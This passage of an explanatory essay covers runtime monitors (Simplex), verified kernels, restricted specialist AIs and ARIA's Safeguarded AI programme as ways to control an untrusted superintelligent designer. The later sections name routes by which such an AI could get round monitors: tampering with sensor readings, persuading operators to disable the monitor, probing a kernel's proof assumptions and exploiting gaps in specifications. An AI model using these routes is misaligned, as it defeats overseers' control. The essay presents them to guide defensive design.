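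*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible states, which break no safety rule, and recoverable ones, from which the backup can keep the machine safe forever. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, ten metres from the wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but not a recoverable one, because it can't stop in time. The switching rule has to keep the car in recoverable states, with a margin for what might happen between checks.

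The monitor needs only the car's distance and speed, whether the driver is a student, a neural network or a superintelligence. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a case in which the opaque controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

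Hobbs and colleagues point out that proving such a system safe gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof when they change that controller. This is a great advantage for a superintelligence's designs, because the length of the proof depends on the machine and the hazard it must avoid, not on how intelligent the controller is. But Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase people's confidence in a controller they already have some reason to trust, not replace that trust.

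Even the backup can be opaque. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks while the machine is running. In one of its case studies, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, although the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that systems of this kind check a whole sequence of proposed commands, and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. A superintelligence could therefore design both the main controller and the backup, provided people understood the check.

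Every such system needs a safe state it can switch to. Cars can stop, aircraft can circle and spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A plan for ending an epidemic has no such state, because the disease keeps spreading if people abandon the plan. An organism that reproduces outside the laboratory may not have one either.

### What it costs to prove a small part correct

Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part will act in time, and that it will work correctly despite every fault they have allowed for. When both parts run on one computer, the simple part's protection depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory and the processor.

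The best-known example of a proved kernel is seL4. In 2009, researchers at Trustworthy Systems first completed the proof that it meets its specification. According to the group's *Proof Statistics*, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 in assembly language, which is closer to the machine's own instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code it covered.

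The researchers found 160 bugs in the kernel, 144 of them during the proof. Designing, writing and proving it took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, and they thought they could do it again in less than ten. If effort grew in proportion to length, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years at the original rate. So the part that people rely on has to be small, or proofs have to take much less work.

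The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the code covered by the proof departs from its specification. People have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what lies outside the proof. The hardware must work as described, and nobody must have tampered with it. The assembly code and the start-up code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so it would not rule out Lampson's trick of signalling by keeping the processor busy.

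People can examine a short list of assumptions much more easily than thousands of lines of code. But a superintelligence looking for a way around the kernel would look at the same list.

AI is making proofs easier to produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test based on seL4. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites a larger test in which general-purpose language models received only specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded in 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A proof checker can test these proofs, but engineers still have to check that the specification is right.

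### Limiting what the opaque part knows

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed directly restricting the part people don't understand. In a 2019 report that reframed superintelligence as a collection of services, he argued that people can know what a system is for and control what it can access without knowing how its algorithm works. For example, a translation service could receive a text and return the translation, with access to nothing else.

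In an earlier proposal, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, explained how people might also limit what such a system knows. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity. The method has four steps:

1. A capable AI rewrites a learning system in as few bits as it can, while preserving the system's ability to learn a range of subjects.
2. The short version leaves out whatever people could teach it later, such as vocabulary, history and most of biology.
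3. People teach each copy one speciality and keep a record of what they have taught it.
4. After each task, they restore the copy to its earlier state, so that it does not build up knowledge from the tasks.

One copy might then be superhuman at designing hypersonic aircraft but know nothing about language or politics. The rewriting would drop everything the system did not need for learning, so people could remove unwanted knowledge or plans without having to find and understand them.

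A system's size in bits limits how many arbitrary facts it can contain. A system of ten million bits cannot include a telephone directory that takes 100 million bits to describe. But dangerous facts can be short. A password of 20 random letters and digits takes only about 120 bits. The limit also doesn't restrict what a system can work out. For example, a page or two of code can generate the chess endgame databases.

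Drexler acknowledges that it may be extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from what it is taught. An AI that designs aircraft, for instance, needs to know the density of air and the strength of gravity, from which it could infer a good deal about the planet. He also assumes that people would begin before the AI had any reason to work against them. Today's leading AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so developers would have to build his specialists very differently.

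A specialist alone is of limited use, so Drexler would combine several. In his outline of an engineering system, one specialist discusses the requirements with the user and another turns them into a physical specification. Others generate designs and test them in simulations, but never talk to the user. That would make it harder for those specialists to persuade people to accept a bad design. But Drexler warns that a combination of safe specialists could itself become dangerous, and contracts between modules only partly solve this problem.

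### Proofs about the physical world

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should control powerful AI by requiring proofs of safety, which AI systems could find and simple programs could check. The next year David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
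- **Specification:** an exact statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a way to establish that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model might be a set of equations for how voltages change when demand rises or a line fails. The specification might be that the chance of a major blackout in any year stays below one in a thousand. The verifier would check a proof that the controller meets this specification in the model.

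Such a proof doesn't have to follow every possible course of events. A marble released from rest below the rim of a bowl loses energy to friction as it rolls, so it can never go over the edge, whatever path it takes. Engineers call a quantity that falls like this energy a Lyapunov function, and they use such functions to work out recoverable regions for Simplex. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a UK research programme, that AI could search for quantities like this in systems too complicated for people to find them. A small, trusted checker would then confirm that the quantity behaves as claimed throughout the model.

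### When the model is wrong

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to models, and that nobody has models of living things or societies complete enough to prove strong claims about them. An incomplete model could also make the car unsafe. On a wet road, its brakes might slow it by only 4 metres a second every second, so it would need 50 metres to stop from 20 metres a second. A monitor that took control 28 metres from the wall would let the car hit it at about 48 km/h, even though the proof contained no mistake, because the proof assumed a dry road.

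Hobbs and colleagues accept that a guarantee fails when a machine departs significantly from its model, and suggest models that allow for a range of conditions. If the monitor always assumed a wet road, it would take control about 54 metres from the wall and stop the car in time on a wet or dry road. Engineers can do this for brakes because they can measure how slippery roads get. With a new organism, they might not know which conditions to vary.

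People can sometimes manage without an exact model. Foo notes that chemical engineers rarely have a precise model of their process, so they may have to find the recoverable region by experiment. They can begin with a small vat, where a failure does little harm. It would be much harder to find out by experiment how far a policy can push a society before it cannot recover.

Ammann's plan also includes monitors that compare what happens with what the world model predicts. These would help if the warning came early enough. If a monitor detected a car's wheels slipping 100 metres from the wall, the car could still stop, but at 28 metres it would be too late.

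### When nobody can write the specification

Sha's example of a pain-relief pump shows how engineers can avoid defining harm. After surgery, a patient can press a button to get more morphine, which is lethal in large doses. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. A limit on milligrams per hour is exact, and a simple device can enforce it.

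But the doctors want the patient to come to no harm, and the limit is only a substitute for that. A dose that is safe for most people might stop someone with sleep apnoea from breathing. A rule against causing any harm wouldn't work either, because almost every useful drug has side effects that doctors have to weigh against the pain.

A capable designer makes this gap more dangerous. A superintelligence could find designs that meet every limit in a specification but cause harm that nobody thought to limit, just as the program exploited gaps in how physicists measured a detector's sensitivity.

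Ammann expects proofs to become easy enough to produce that trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine very carefully. The UK programme therefore includes work on tools to search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and on ways for the people affected to decide which risks are acceptable. This work could make specifications better and fairer, but it would not reveal a harm that neither the public nor the experts had imagined.

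### What a simple monitor can recognise

The monitors for the car and the F-16 work because they can detect danger from a few measurements. But the harm a DNA sequence could do depends on how living cells would use it, and a monitor that could work this out for every new sequence would probably be too complicated for people to verify. A simpler monitor could look for known dangerous sequences, but it might miss a new one. Keeping designs in a sealed laboratory would be simpler still, but that suits only designs that never have to leave it.

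A superintelligence could also attack the monitor's measurements instead of its logic. If it could alter the speed sensor, the monitor would calculate the wrong braking distance even with its logic intact. It might also persuade an operator to disable the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues discuss whether to let people turn such systems off as a design choice, since a monitor that intervenes wrongly can be a nuisance or a danger. If the designer is untrustworthy, people should at least give the monitor its own sensors and keep the designer from communicating with anyone who can turn the monitor off.

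### What restrictions cost

A monitor also prevents some safe actions. One that is always set for a wet road brakes almost twice as early as necessary on a dry one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a more general version of this problem, in which a restrictive proof of safety leads to overcautious switching.

Foo reports that using a backup often sacrifices little performance, because engineers build the backup to cope with as many conditions as possible, and the complex controller usually copes with fewer. This might not be true of a superintelligence. A superhuman pilot might be able to fly manoeuvres from which no simple controller could recover, and a Simplex switching rule would forbid these. People would then benefit from the pilot's skill only in situations where the backup could recover. Companies or armies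 that removed the backup might gain an advantage over those that kept it.

### The narrower uses that remain

Some uses avoid most of these objections. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme produced flight-control software with formal proofs, including for a helicopter that carried people, and expert attackers could not break the software. The proofs were about what software could do, so nobody had to define harm to people.

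The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards uses like this. ARIA, the agency that runs it, originally wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said AI had advanced faster than he expected. The agency cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected general models to gain many of the same abilities. It moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof.

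ARIA later dropped its planned second round of physical applications. According to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk models from general release. Ammann, who has since taken over from Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £59 million programme now focuses on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. These projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

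ARIA's reason for these changes was not that the method had failed on physical systems. The first round of physical projects will still finish, and Ammann hopes to return to areas such as energy and medical devices as the tools improve. But the programme ends in 2027, so it is now less likely to produce the large physical demonstrations that could have tested Dickson's objection.

Even in cybersecurity, proofs cover only part of the problem. In its call for proposals, ARIA focuses on attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer, and attributes 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to them. Other attacks also depend on things like deceiving staff or tampering with suppliers, which no proof about the code can prevent.

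ARIA also accepts that a specification may be incomplete. It planned the projects in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build a system and prove that it meets its specification, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results. If the attackers break code that has a valid proof, they have found something that the specification or the assumptions left out.
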